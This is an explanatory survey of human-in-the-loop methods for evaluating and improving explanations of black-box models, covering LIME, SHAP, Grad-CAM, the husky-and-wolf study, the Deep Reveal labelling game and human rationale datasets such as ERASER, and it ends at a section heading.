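# Human-in-the-loop methods for evaluating and improving explanations of black-box machine learning models

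## Black-box models, their explanations, and the four roles of people

A black-box model is a machine learning model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal reasoning they cannot readily follow. Most deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and language software, are black boxes. An engineer with full access to an image classifier can print every number inside it and still not know why it labelled a photograph "wolf". Explanation methods try to give people a usable account of the model's behaviour. In human-in-the-loop methods, people play four roles. They supply knowledge from which researchers build explanations, test explanations, serve as subjects in studies of how readers understand them, and correct explanations or the models behind them.

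Many systems do not need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave postal-code sorting and ad serving as examples, since mistakes there have minor consequences or long use has shown that the system works. They traced the need for explanation to "incompleteness", meaning that the people who build a system often cannot specify everything they want from it. A bank may want a fair credit model but be unable to list every hidden factor that could make the model discriminate. Someone who can see the model's reasons can judge them by a standard that nobody has managed to formalize.

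Tocchetti and Brambilla (2022), in *The Role of Human Knowledge in Explainable AI*, used a definition that requires an explanation to be both an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. The basic reason for putting people in the loop is that computers can check accuracy, at least partly, but not comprehensibility.

### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is the attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. When the scores are laid over an image, they form a saliency map, which usually marks the regions that contributed most in bright colour. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are three attribution methods that appear often in studies with people.

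Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs nothing from the model except answers. To explain one prediction, it cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise (words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image) and makes thousands of altered copies with some of the pieces deleted or greyed out. It records the model's output for each copy and then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with copies close to the original counting for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

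$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black-box model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $z'$ is the list of pieces still present in that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of words in an explanation, so a limit on human patience sits inside the mathematics.

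SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 10 with no information, 30 with only the income, 20 with only the job, and 60 with both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the job, so SHAP assigns it the average, 30. The same calculation gives the job 20, and the two values add up to the 50-point difference between the starting and final scores. The number of possible orders grows rapidly with the number of features, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the average or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

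Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016) explains convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of that period, and needs access to their internals. These networks contain feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the score for a class, such as "wolf", is to each map in a late layer, then adds up the maps, weighted by those sensitivities. It sets negative values to zero, enlarges the result to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap.

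An attribution shows where the evidence for a prediction lies, but the viewer must decide what that evidence is. A concept explanation describes the evidence using concepts, which are features people can name, such as "fin" or "handle". It might attribute the label "fish" to a fin and a pair of gills. A rule gives a condition and a result, such as "if the applicant has missed two payments, refuse the loan". Free-text reasons are ordinary sentences, which a language model can write about its own answer or a separate program can write about another model's.

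Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of a loan, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that people who must justify a single decision need local explanations, while scientists and people looking for bias need global ones. LIME produces local explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues added a step that selects a few predictions whose explanations together cover the most important features, for readers who do not have time to examine many.

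Post hoc methods, such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, explain a model after it has been trained. The alternative is to build the explanation in by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it, which is impossible when the model is itself the explanation.

### Four properties that can come apart

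Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider good reasons. Understandability is how well the intended reader can grasp and use it. Simulatability is how well someone can predict the model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Researchers usually express simulatability as a gain in correct predictions.

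One classifier from the LIME paper shows that these properties are distinct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to sort messages from internet discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it sorted 94% of the held-out messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages came from the atheism group. The classifier had learned to rely on a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it.

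That list of words is easy to read and faithful to the classifier, at least as far as LIME's approximation goes, but it is thoroughly implausible. An invented list with "God", "church" and "prayer" on it would have been plausible but false. The classifier's complete formula would be perfectly faithful but of no use to a reader. The implausible list is the valuable one here because it supports simulatability. A reader who knows about "Posting" can guess that a devout message containing that word may well be classified as atheist, while a reader of the invented list would guess the opposite.

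*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that free-text explanations are a persistent risk. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to imitate them, but nothing in the training ties its output to what the model computed. When an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, since a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the model was right. The practical harm is overreliance, or accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

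Plausibility and faithfulness are separable in principle, but they can still be related in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility scores for language models' free-text reasons with a measure of faithfulness taken from the models' internal activity, and found that the two rose together on two datasets. The sample was small, and plausibility was judged by another language model, GPT-4o. The result gives some hope that better models also write more faithful reasons, but it doesn't show that a convincing explanation is a faithful one.

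### Four roles for people

Tocchetti and Brambilla's survey sorts the work people do on explanations into four roles: collecting knowledge, evaluating explanations, studying how people understand them, and improving explanations and models. Tocchetti's doctoral dissertation at Politecnico di Milano, *Model Explainability Through Human Knowledge and Crowdsourcing* (2024), repeats the substance of the survey and gives the figures for the survey's literature search.

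Tocchetti and Brambilla's search covered 2017 to 2022. They paired six terms for explainability, such as "explainable AI", with eight for human knowledge, such as "crowdsourcing", and ran all 48 pairs through Google Scholar and Scopus. Google Scholar returned 3,718 results, of which 2,056 were distinct; they took only the first 100 for each pair because they had noticed that relevance dropped after about the 80th. Scopus returned 327, of which 216 were distinct. Merging the lists left 2,197 unique articles. They screened these by hand, kept the ones in which people or their knowledge played a fundamental part, and followed up the reference lists. The resulting review organizes the literature under sensible headings, but it does not pool results or estimate how well any of the methods work.

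Collecting knowledge means asking people for the information used to build explanations. In one project that Tocchetti describes, Mishra and a colleague showed people a picture with its correct label and asked them to outline the object and the features they recognised it by. The outlines and their names were then used to build concept-based explanations. Balayn and colleagues collected knowledge through a two-player game modelled on *Guess Who?*, in which players identify a hidden card by asking questions. The answers record what a thing has and, more unusually, what it lacks.

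Evaluation tests the explanation itself. Lu and colleagues adapted a guessing game called Peek-a-boom to test saliency maps. A person tries to name the object in an image as its regions are revealed, starting with those the explanation method ranks as most important. A method does well if people can recognise the object from these regions. However, a region from which a person can recognise a dog is not necessarily the one the classifier used.

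In studies of understanding, researchers want to learn about the reader. Feng and Boyd-Graber had people play a quiz in which the question appeared word by word, alongside a model's suggestions and explanations, and players could stop the display as soon as they felt able to answer. Experts could ignore bad suggestions, but novices trusted the model too much and gave wrong answers as a result. Both groups saw the same explanations on the same screen, so no score computed from the explanations alone could have shown this difference.

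People can also help improve explanations and models. Mitsuhara and colleagues had experts edit an image classifier's attention maps by hand to emphasize the right areas, then trained the network further on the edited maps. This improved both the explanations and the classifier's performance. Other projects let users of a tool that detects automated social media accounts say whether they agree with its verdict and how they would change its explanation.

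### The husky-and-wolf experiment

The best-known demonstration of what an explanation can do for a person comes from the LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On a further 60 photographs, it behaved as intended, predicting "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

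The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which greyed out all but the decisive patches, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, or the background, as something the classifier might be using.

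| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large. The two numbers on the right add up to more than 27, so at least one student must have mentioned the snow and still trusted the classifier, which shows that a person can notice a flaw without withdrawing trust.

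This is not strong evidence for explanations in general. There was no comparison group, and seeing ten photographs and answering the same question twice might have changed some answers without any help from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues noted the small sample. The flaw was also easy to show with LIME, since snow occupies a region of the picture and has a name. LIME would miss other flaws. Their paper gives the example of a model that calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, which no set of patches can show. And because the classifier was bad by design, distrust was always the correct response, so the experiment could not show whether the same explanations would have made students distrust a good model.

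Even so, the study has a place for each of the four roles. It evaluated LIME, with the rise from 12 to 25 as the score. It also examined understanding, since the students explained in their own words how they thought the classifier worked and whether they would rely on it. Less obviously, the students contributed knowledge. LIME's output contained only patches of pixels, and the students supplied the word "snow" and the knowledge that snow is not part of a wolf. A knowledge-collection project would have stored those answers and reused them.

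The husky experiment did not ask people to improve a model, but another experiment in the same paper did. Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the classifier for Christianity and atheism, which did far worse on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages (57.3% correct) than on held-out messages (94%). They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had no training in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed. Each looked at ten explained predictions and marked words that the classifier should ignore. Ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of those, giving 50, and a third round gave 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and the different lines of classifiers grew more alike. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes, so three rounds took just under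 11 minutes. The workers could do this because the spurious features were words, which are easy to delete, whereas it is harder to make an image classifier ignore snow.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguished three levels of human involvement in testing explanations, and their terms for these levels became standard in the field.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality and compute a score for it, called an automatic metric. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by training classifiers that could use at most ten features for any input, so that the right answer was known. They found that LIME recovered more than 90% of the features those classifiers relied on. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but the proxy may not reflect what helps people. A brevity metric, for example, favors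 shorter explanations without measuring whether they help readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended this kind of evaluation for proxies already validated in experiments with people. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people on a simplified task. It can use lay subjects, which makes it affordable. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed designs in which people choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer. The second design tests simulatability, so people must predict the model's output whether or not it is correct. Choosing between explanations mostly measures plausibility, while the other two tasks are harder for an explanation to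 pass just by being appealing. The husky experiment belongs at this level because it used real students and a made-up problem.

Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task with the help of explanations. For example, a study might measure whether doctors diagnose patients better. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, found it rare in that field because of the expense. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include a demanding baseline: how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

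The levels are supposed to inform one another, which requires researchers to run studies with people. Studies on real tasks should show which simplified tasks keep the essentials, and studies on those simplified tasks should show which automatic metrics to trust.

### How often researchers ask people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the explainable AI papers that include a human evaluation. The team, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement in an evaluation. Three people scored each paper. They set aside 16 as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237, which is 54% of the relevant papers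 and 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told the laboratory's news page that the team had expected 30 or 40%.

The 0.7% figure calls for caution because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. A paper was read only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "user study" or "participants". The search would have missed the LIME paper, for example. Its abstract mentions experiments "with human subjects" but contains neither the phrases used to identify explainable AI nor those used to identify human testing. The search also excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. The count of 128 is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues note that even if the count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people.

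Their rule for what counts was also strict. A paper scored zero if it compared its explanations with regions or words that people had marked beforehand, whereas Tocchetti and Brambilla's survey classifies such comparisons as evaluation with human knowledge. Both choices are defensible, because the marked data reflects human judgement but nobody reads an explanation during the test.

Surveys that read fewer papers more closely have found higher rates of user studies. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal examples. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, found user studies in 11% of the papers it surveyed, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. It did not include conferences on human-computer interaction,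 where user studies are more common. The share in mainstream machine learning research is probably closer to 10–20% than to one in 140, which is still low for a field meant to help people understand models.

A human study does not guarantee a good evaluation. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students to stand in for pilots, doctors or security analysts. In many papers, the evaluation consisted of asking people whether they found the method explainable, or having them choose between the new explanation and an obviously defective alternative.

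The studies that do exist have mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including the wrong ones, and that individual explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them only the model's confidence. It also cites a 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found that results on trust, usability, understanding and joint performance often conflicted between studies.

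## Collecting names for what an image classifier detects through a guessing game

In the husky experiment, LIME marked patches of pixels and the students supplied the word "snow". *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024) builds an explanation method around this kind of human naming. Software finds the regions of a photograph that matter to a convolutional network at successive layers, and players of an online game called Deep Reveal name those regions. The resulting explanation, an Interpretable Network Visualization (INV), is a chart with one column per layer. Each column holds a few saliency maps, each with a weight and its three best labels.

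The labels address an ambiguity in saliency maps. When Grad-CAM highlights a cat's nose, the network may be responding to the nose, the whiskers or the texture of the fur.

### From feature maps to fragments

The team at Politecnico di Milano used VGG-16, an older image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They trained it to sort photographs into ten classes, including church, chainsaw, French horn and tench, a freshwater fish. It reached 97.45% accuracy on validation images, according to Tocchetti, who worked on the project. They chose 50 correctly classified photographs, five from each class, and analysed the last nine convolutional layers because earlier ones respond mainly to edges and outlines.

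Each of the nine layers produces 256 or 512 feature maps. For a photograph of a chainsaw, Grad-CAM gives each map a weight for the class "chainsaw", and the procedure discards maps whose weight is negative, zero or below a small threshold. On average over the 50 photographs, it kept 14.6% of the maps in the last layer, which carried 78.4% of the weight, and 52.7% of the maps in the earliest of the nine layers, which carried 70.2%. The evidence is therefore much more concentrated in the deeper layers. Because the procedure drops maps with negative weight, the chart cannot show anything in the photograph that counted against "chainsaw".

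Dozens of maps per layer are still too many for a person to look at. The procedure compresses each map into a shorter list of numbers and groups the maps that are active in the same part of the photograph. It tries every number of groups from three to eight and keeps the one that gives the most compact and best-separated groups. Each group $C$ then becomes a single "cluster map":

$$w_C = \sum_{j \in C} w_j, \qquad A_C = \frac{1}{w_C}\sum_{j \in C} w_j A^j$$

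Here $A^j$ is a feature map and $w_j$ its Grad-CAM weight. Summing $w_C A_C$ over all the clusters gives the same weighted sum that Grad-CAM would compute from those feature maps, so the clustering splits the Grad-CAM heatmap into parts without changing the total. A second threshold keeps only clusters with at least a third of the weight of the heaviest cluster in their layer and at least half the layer's average weight. This left 1,954 cluster maps across the 50 photographs, or a little over four per layer per photograph.

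The software hides all of a photograph except the 2% of pixels that the cluster map highlights most strongly. Bianchi and colleagues chose this over laying the map on the full photograph and asking people what it highlights, because people who know the subject of a picture stop looking closely at the highlighted part. For example, they may write "soccer field" when the map highlights a patch of grass in a picture of a football match.

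### Playing Deep Reveal

A player sees the fragment and six class names, one correct and five random. The player starts with 300 points and can spend 50 to enlarge the visible area, up to five times, to a maximum of 30% of the photograph. This gradual reveal resembles the Peek-a-boom game that Lu and colleagues used to evaluate saliency maps. After choosing a class, the player types the features that helped identify it and earns another 25 points. Someone who sees part of an orange casing might choose "chainsaw" and type "engine" and "orange". The game doesn't provide a list of features because a list could prompt players to report things they had not noticed.

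Bianchi and colleagues shared the game with 210 people, mostly computer engineering students, who could type in Italian or English. Tocchetti reports that they played 7,948 games, guessed correctly in 90% of them and gave up in 110. They asked for an average of 1.6 enlargements per game and typed 9,968 labels. There were about four games per cluster map, so the name of any one region depends on the answers of about four people.

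### From typed words to a finished chart

The labels needed a lot of cleaning. The Italian ones were translated automatically, and the team then corrected some by hand, such as "Esso", the oil company, which had been translated as "it". The software removed class names and filler words. It then used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns phrases into lists of numbers, to group phrases with similar meanings under one word. This left 430 distinct labels, but some synonyms were not merged. In one church photograph, "cross" and "crucifix" remained separate features.

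Each label's score is the number of times players gave it, minus 0.1 for each enlargement those players used. If three players type "engine" and use two enlargements between them, "engine" scores 2.8. A label that comes only from players who guessed wrong counts for a quarter as much. Tocchetti instead multiplies the count by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.5 as players reveal more of the picture. Both formulas are rules of thumb, and with four players per region, the choice between them could change which label ranks first.

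If two cluster maps in the same layer have the same top label, the software merges them and adds their weights. This reduced the 1,954 maps to 1,192. The players' word choices therefore affect the weights as well as the labels, since two maps in a layer that players labeled "engine" become one feature with their combined weight.

In the finished chart for the chainsaw, the engine and the blade have the most weight in the last layers, and the handle and the colour also contribute. Trees, wood and grass matter slightly in the earlier layers and not at all in the deeper ones. The team also pooled the charts for all five chainsaw photographs to describe the class as a whole, and the chain and the handle ranked highest. Five photographs are very few for a global explanation, and Tocchetti calls these results preliminary.

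### Does the network use what the player named?

Grad-CAM's weights indicate only that activity in the part of the photograph showing the engine raised the chainsaw score, although a reader of the chart will probably conclude that the network recognises an engine. The software groups feature maps by location, so a map that responds to orange and one that responds to the shape of an engine can end up in the same cluster. The players then name whatever would help a *person* guess the object, because the game rewards this. In the church photograph, one cluster map mostly covered sky, but players still favoured the labels "steeple" and "cross".

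Some players had mentioned orange, the chainsaw's colour, so the researchers gave the network a plain orange picture, which it classified as "chainsaw". This suggests that colour alone can be enough, which the label "engine" would have concealed. However, the test needs a control, because a network with ten classes assigns one of them even to a blank picture, and other plain colours might have produced the same result. Recolouring the saw in the original photograph and measuring how far the score fell would also show whether the colour mattered in that particular decision.

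A similar test with the tench revealed the opposite error. The chart gave the fish's scales little importance, especially in the deeper layers, but the network confidently classified an image of only a scale pattern as "tench". An INV can therefore omit a feature that the network has learned.

Bianchi and colleagues also checked the tench labels with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). In this method, a researcher collects pictures of a concept, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other pictures, and measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small step in that direction. They tested the five most important labels, with 20 to 30 pictures for each and 50 random runs. All five scored high, although "eye" scored somewhat lower than its weight in the INV would suggest. One of the five was "person". Photographs of tench often include the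 angler who caught the fish, and the network had learned to use the angler as evidence. This is the strongest result in the study because players with no access to the network's internals named a spurious feature, and a separate method then confirmed it.

TCAV is also limited because its results depend on the pictures chosen to represent the concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) describes a related problem with concept explanations more generally. In its main example, an explanation method explains the label "bedroom" with a combination of 37 concepts, several of them harder for a model to learn than "bedroom" itself. A network seems unlikely to recognise a bedroom by first recognising something more difficult.

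Concepts also tend to occur together, as anglers and riverbanks do, which makes it hard to tell which one the network relies on. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) tries to separate them. People identify the concepts a model might be using, an algorithm infers how those concepts influence one another, and a further calculation estimates each concept's causal effect on the model's output. For a single photograph, a more direct check is to edit out the angler, leave the fish and run the classifier again.

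### How readers rated the charts

The team asked 165 people, 71% of them with a background in AI, to compare INVs with other explanations. For each method, participants read a short description, looked at four examples and rated the method from 1 to 7 on five scales. The simplified INV showed only the last layer, with one label per map.

| Average rating | Understandable | Useful | Trustworthy | Informative | Satisfying |
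|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.99 | 5.91 | 5.62 | 5.02 | 5.57 |
| LIME | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.56 | 4.00 | 4.39 |
| SHAP | 4.95 | 4.87 | 4.66 | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| Simplified INV | 6.05 | 5.90 | 5.76 | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| Full INV | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.74 | 5.82 | 5.83 |

The full INV differed significantly from every other method only on informativeness. On the other four scales, neither version differed significantly from plain Grad-CAM, which needs no players. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that INVs are "at least equal" to the alternatives on those scales, but failing to find a difference does not establish equality. Readers unsurprisingly found a chart with nine layers and dozens of labels more informative than a single heatmap. The survey asked them to rate their impressions of the explanations, not to predict what the network would do with a new photograph, so it cannot show whether the labels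 improved simulatability or made readers too confident that they understood the network.

### Other ways to ask

Researchers have tried several other ways of collecting concepts from people. Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) used an outlining task. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents SECA, in which people annotate the areas that a saliency map highlights. *Ready Player One! Eliciting Diverse Knowledge Using A Configurable Game* (Balayn, He and colleagues, 2022) presents FindItOut, a question game for two players. Tocchetti and three colleagues designed another two-player question game, EXP-Crowd.

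| Activity | What people do | What it yields | Tied to one network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Reveal | Guess an object from a fragment and name the clues | Weighted, labelled regions for each layer | Yes |
| Outlining task | Outline and name the features that identify a class | Named regions of a picture | No |
| SECA | Draw boxes around things in highlighted areas and name them | A table of concepts found in each picture | Yes |
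| FindItOut | Ask and answer questions about hidden cards | Statements about what things have, do or lack | No |
| EXP-Crowd | Question a partner about an unseen picture; the partner outlines the features guessed | Features with their outlines | No |

Mishra and Rzeszotarski's main finding was that people in their crowd experiments estimated a model's predictions better when explanations balanced coarse and fine concepts. For example, an explanation can treat a wheel as part of a "vehicle" or as a collection of spokes. Deep Reveal does not control the level of detail, because players choose their own.

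SECA tests more directly whether the model uses a concept. It computes saliency maps for a random sample of pictures, and people record each thing they recognise in a highlighted area, along with attributes such as colour. For example, they might label a highlighted patch on an ambulance "cross" with the attribute "blue". The software merges synonyms and builds a table with a row for each picture and a column for each concept. A statistical test then shows which concepts are associated with which predictions. Users can also query the table about combinations, such as whether the model relies on an orange stripe together with a light, which they cannot do with a single heatmap.

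Balayn and colleagues tested this by planting flaws in classifiers and checking whether SECA found them. In one test, they stamped white dates on pictures of women and yellow dates on pictures of men, then trained a network to tell the two groups apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, "yellow" had an association of 0.94 and "white" had 0.83. In another test, "coat" was statistically significant with an association of 0.19, although the network probably did not use coats. The word was probably significant only because coats appeared next to the stamped text and the saliency maps spilled over onto them. The researchers annotated the pictures themselves, 300 for each task, to keep crowd workers' mistakes out of the results, so the experiment did not show how well the analysis would work with labels from a crowd.

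Question games collect knowledge about the world. One of them, FindItOut, is modelled on *Guess Who?* and has a board of cards such as "teapot". Players take turns asking questions built from a fixed relation and up to five words of their own ("used for" plus "making tea"). The opponent answers yes, no, maybe or unclear, and the asker turns over the cards it rules out. Players cannot use words that share a root with a card on the board, and they must ask two or three questions before guessing. One turn can show that teapots are for making tea, that shoes are not, and that this distinguishes the two. In 2,430 rounds, 125 players produced more than 150,000 such statements, over 60 per round.

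In EXP-Crowd, one player knows only a broad category, such as "animal", and asks closed questions. The other player sees a picture, for example of a zebra, answers the questions, and outlines each correctly guessed feature on the picture.

No classifier takes part in either game, so the answers are not evidence of what a network computes. But once another method has found a network's concepts, the answers can be used to judge them. For example, if a saliency map and its labels suggest that a network identifies tench partly by hands, a table of facts about fish can be used to flag this as wrong automatically.

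The form of the question also affects what people notice. Annotators tend to mark the obvious parts of an image, such as the title of a résumé, and ignore the rest. *Efficiently Crowdsourcing Visual Importance with Punch-Hole Annotation* (2024) proposes hiding one small patch at a time and asking whether the person can still answer a question about the image. If they can, the patch was not essential. This method replaces an open-ended judgement with yes-or-no questions, but it measures importance to people and doesn't collect names.

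### Checking labels, and when to ask an expert

Deep Reveal had one direct check on its players. Everyone's third game showed the same easy picture, and the team discarded all the labels of anyone who got it wrong. Only one person failed the check. It catches people who click at random, but not attentive players who name the wrong thing. SECA discards annotations from workers who spend too little time on a picture. It also assigns several workers to each picture to get a wider range of concepts, and relies on the later statistical test to filter out stray errors.

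Another option is to restrict the vocabulary. For *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers annotated 1,050 images by ticking every applicable concept on a prepared list, which included "pillow", "skyscraper" and "shower stall and screen door". A list avoids the "cross" and "crucifix" problem, but workers can't report a feature that isn't on it.

When players disagree, Deep Reveal in effect takes a vote and keeps the top three labels. This can go wrong, as it did with the French horn. Most players described its material and colour, with words such as "gold" and "brass". A few gave more specific descriptions, but these scored too low to count. Tocchetti judged the resulting chart poor. Players also told the team that they sometimes did not know the name of what they were looking at.

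Disagreement can be informative too. *Who is this Explanation for?* (Celino, 2020) cites an image-classification project in which people tended to disagree about the pictures that the classifier was unsure of. A scoring rule that keeps only the most popular words loses this information, whereas a chart could show that players disagreed about a region.

Naming what a classifier detects in images of French horns seems to require musicians. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) makes a similar point about telling a violin from a viola, and notes that researchers who need such fine distinctions have to train and test their workers first. But experts can introduce a different error. A horn player might write "rotary valve" for a region where the network responds only to shiny curved metal, and the chart would then wrongly indicate that the network recognizes rotary valves. Bianchi and colleagues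 warn about this, and Tocchetti suggests combining experts and non-experts to get different levels of detail.

Another option may be to have a crowd outline the regions and a specialist name them. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) observes that locating or outlining a structure depends more on what is visible than classifying it does, and may be easier to explain to people without medical training.

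Some features have no name that either group would think of. *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014) gives the example of someone who has never heard of minimalism but can still arrange pictures of living rooms from less to more minimalist. A network could respond to a quality like that, and a game that relies on words would miss it. Asking people which of two pictures is more like a third would at least show that they can see the quality.

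### Models that do the naming

Bianchi and colleagues suggested that large language models could replace the players, which would make the explanations fully automatic but less transparent. Researchers have since automated much of this work. Engineers Ireland's *Artificial intelligence researchers focus on improving models ability to explain predictions* describes an MIT project in which one network picks out the most relevant features that a model has learned, and a language model that can process images puts each feature into plain words. The language model also marks which concepts appear in each training picture. The researchers use those annotations to train a "concept bottleneck", a component that recognises the named concepts so that the final prediction can depend on them.

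*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) finds candidate concepts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, and reserves human subjects for studies in the evaluation. *ConEx* also discovers the concepts for a class without manual supervision, and it links them to saliency maps.

According to *Rounded or Streamlined* (2026), asking a language model to list an object's attributes can leave gaps and often produces concepts that are noisy or irrelevant to what a picture shows. The paper proposes asking first for the object's parts and then for the visible attributes of each part. A language model can supply words that players may not know, such as "valve" for a French horn, and it costs much less than an expert. But like an expert, it may offer the word whether or not the classifier responds to valves.

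In *Agile Deliberation* (2026), people define a concept with help from a generative model. The system finds borderline pictures, which the person uses to refine the definition. The evaluation tested the whole workflow, mainly with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not measure how much the borderline pictures contributed on their own.

Having people approve a model's labels is a weaker check than it may seem, because suggestions change what people report. Deep Reveal withheld suggested features for this reason, and a reviewer who sees "engine" printed beside an orange blur is open to the same influence. A better check would show the same masked fragments to people and a vision model separately. Where their labels differed, researchers would edit the photographs to find out which label better predicted the change in the classifier's score.

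## Using human-marked evidence as an answer key for text explanations

Researchers who study text models usually ask people to mark the words or sentences that justify the right answer, since words don't need to be named as the patches of pixels in Deep Reveal did. This marked evidence is a common form of human rationale, the evidence or reasoning a person gives for their own answer to a task. It can serve as an answer key that a program compares with a model's highlights, so researchers don't have to recruit people again when a new explanation method appears. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found 65 datasets of human explanations for text tasks, which researchers used to improve models' predictions, train models to explain themselves, and grade explanations.

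For grading, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets into one format with one set of scores.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Agreement on evidence (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
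| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer is right, using several sentences | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question about everyday life | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

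Tokens are words and punctuation marks. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as chance.

Most of the markings came from earlier projects, and many were incomplete. Someone marking a film review may stop after finding three damning phrases, because those are enough to call it negative. An explanation that highlights a fourth damning phrase would then lose points when scored against those markings. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the test documents. Two fluent English speakers, paid $8.50 an hour, spent about five minutes on each of 200 film reviews. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports at an average of 31 minutes and $13 per report. Mechanical Turk workers received $1.50 for each BoolQ task, which took 21 minutes on average. This came to a little over $4 an hour, which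 the researchers said they had not intended.

Annotators told to mark all the evidence in the film reviews set aside for validation marked 19% of the text, while the original markings covered about 7%. The answer key also depends on which words annotators are allowed to mark. In e-SNLI, when the two sentences were unrelated, annotators could highlight words only in the second.

### Scoring one film review

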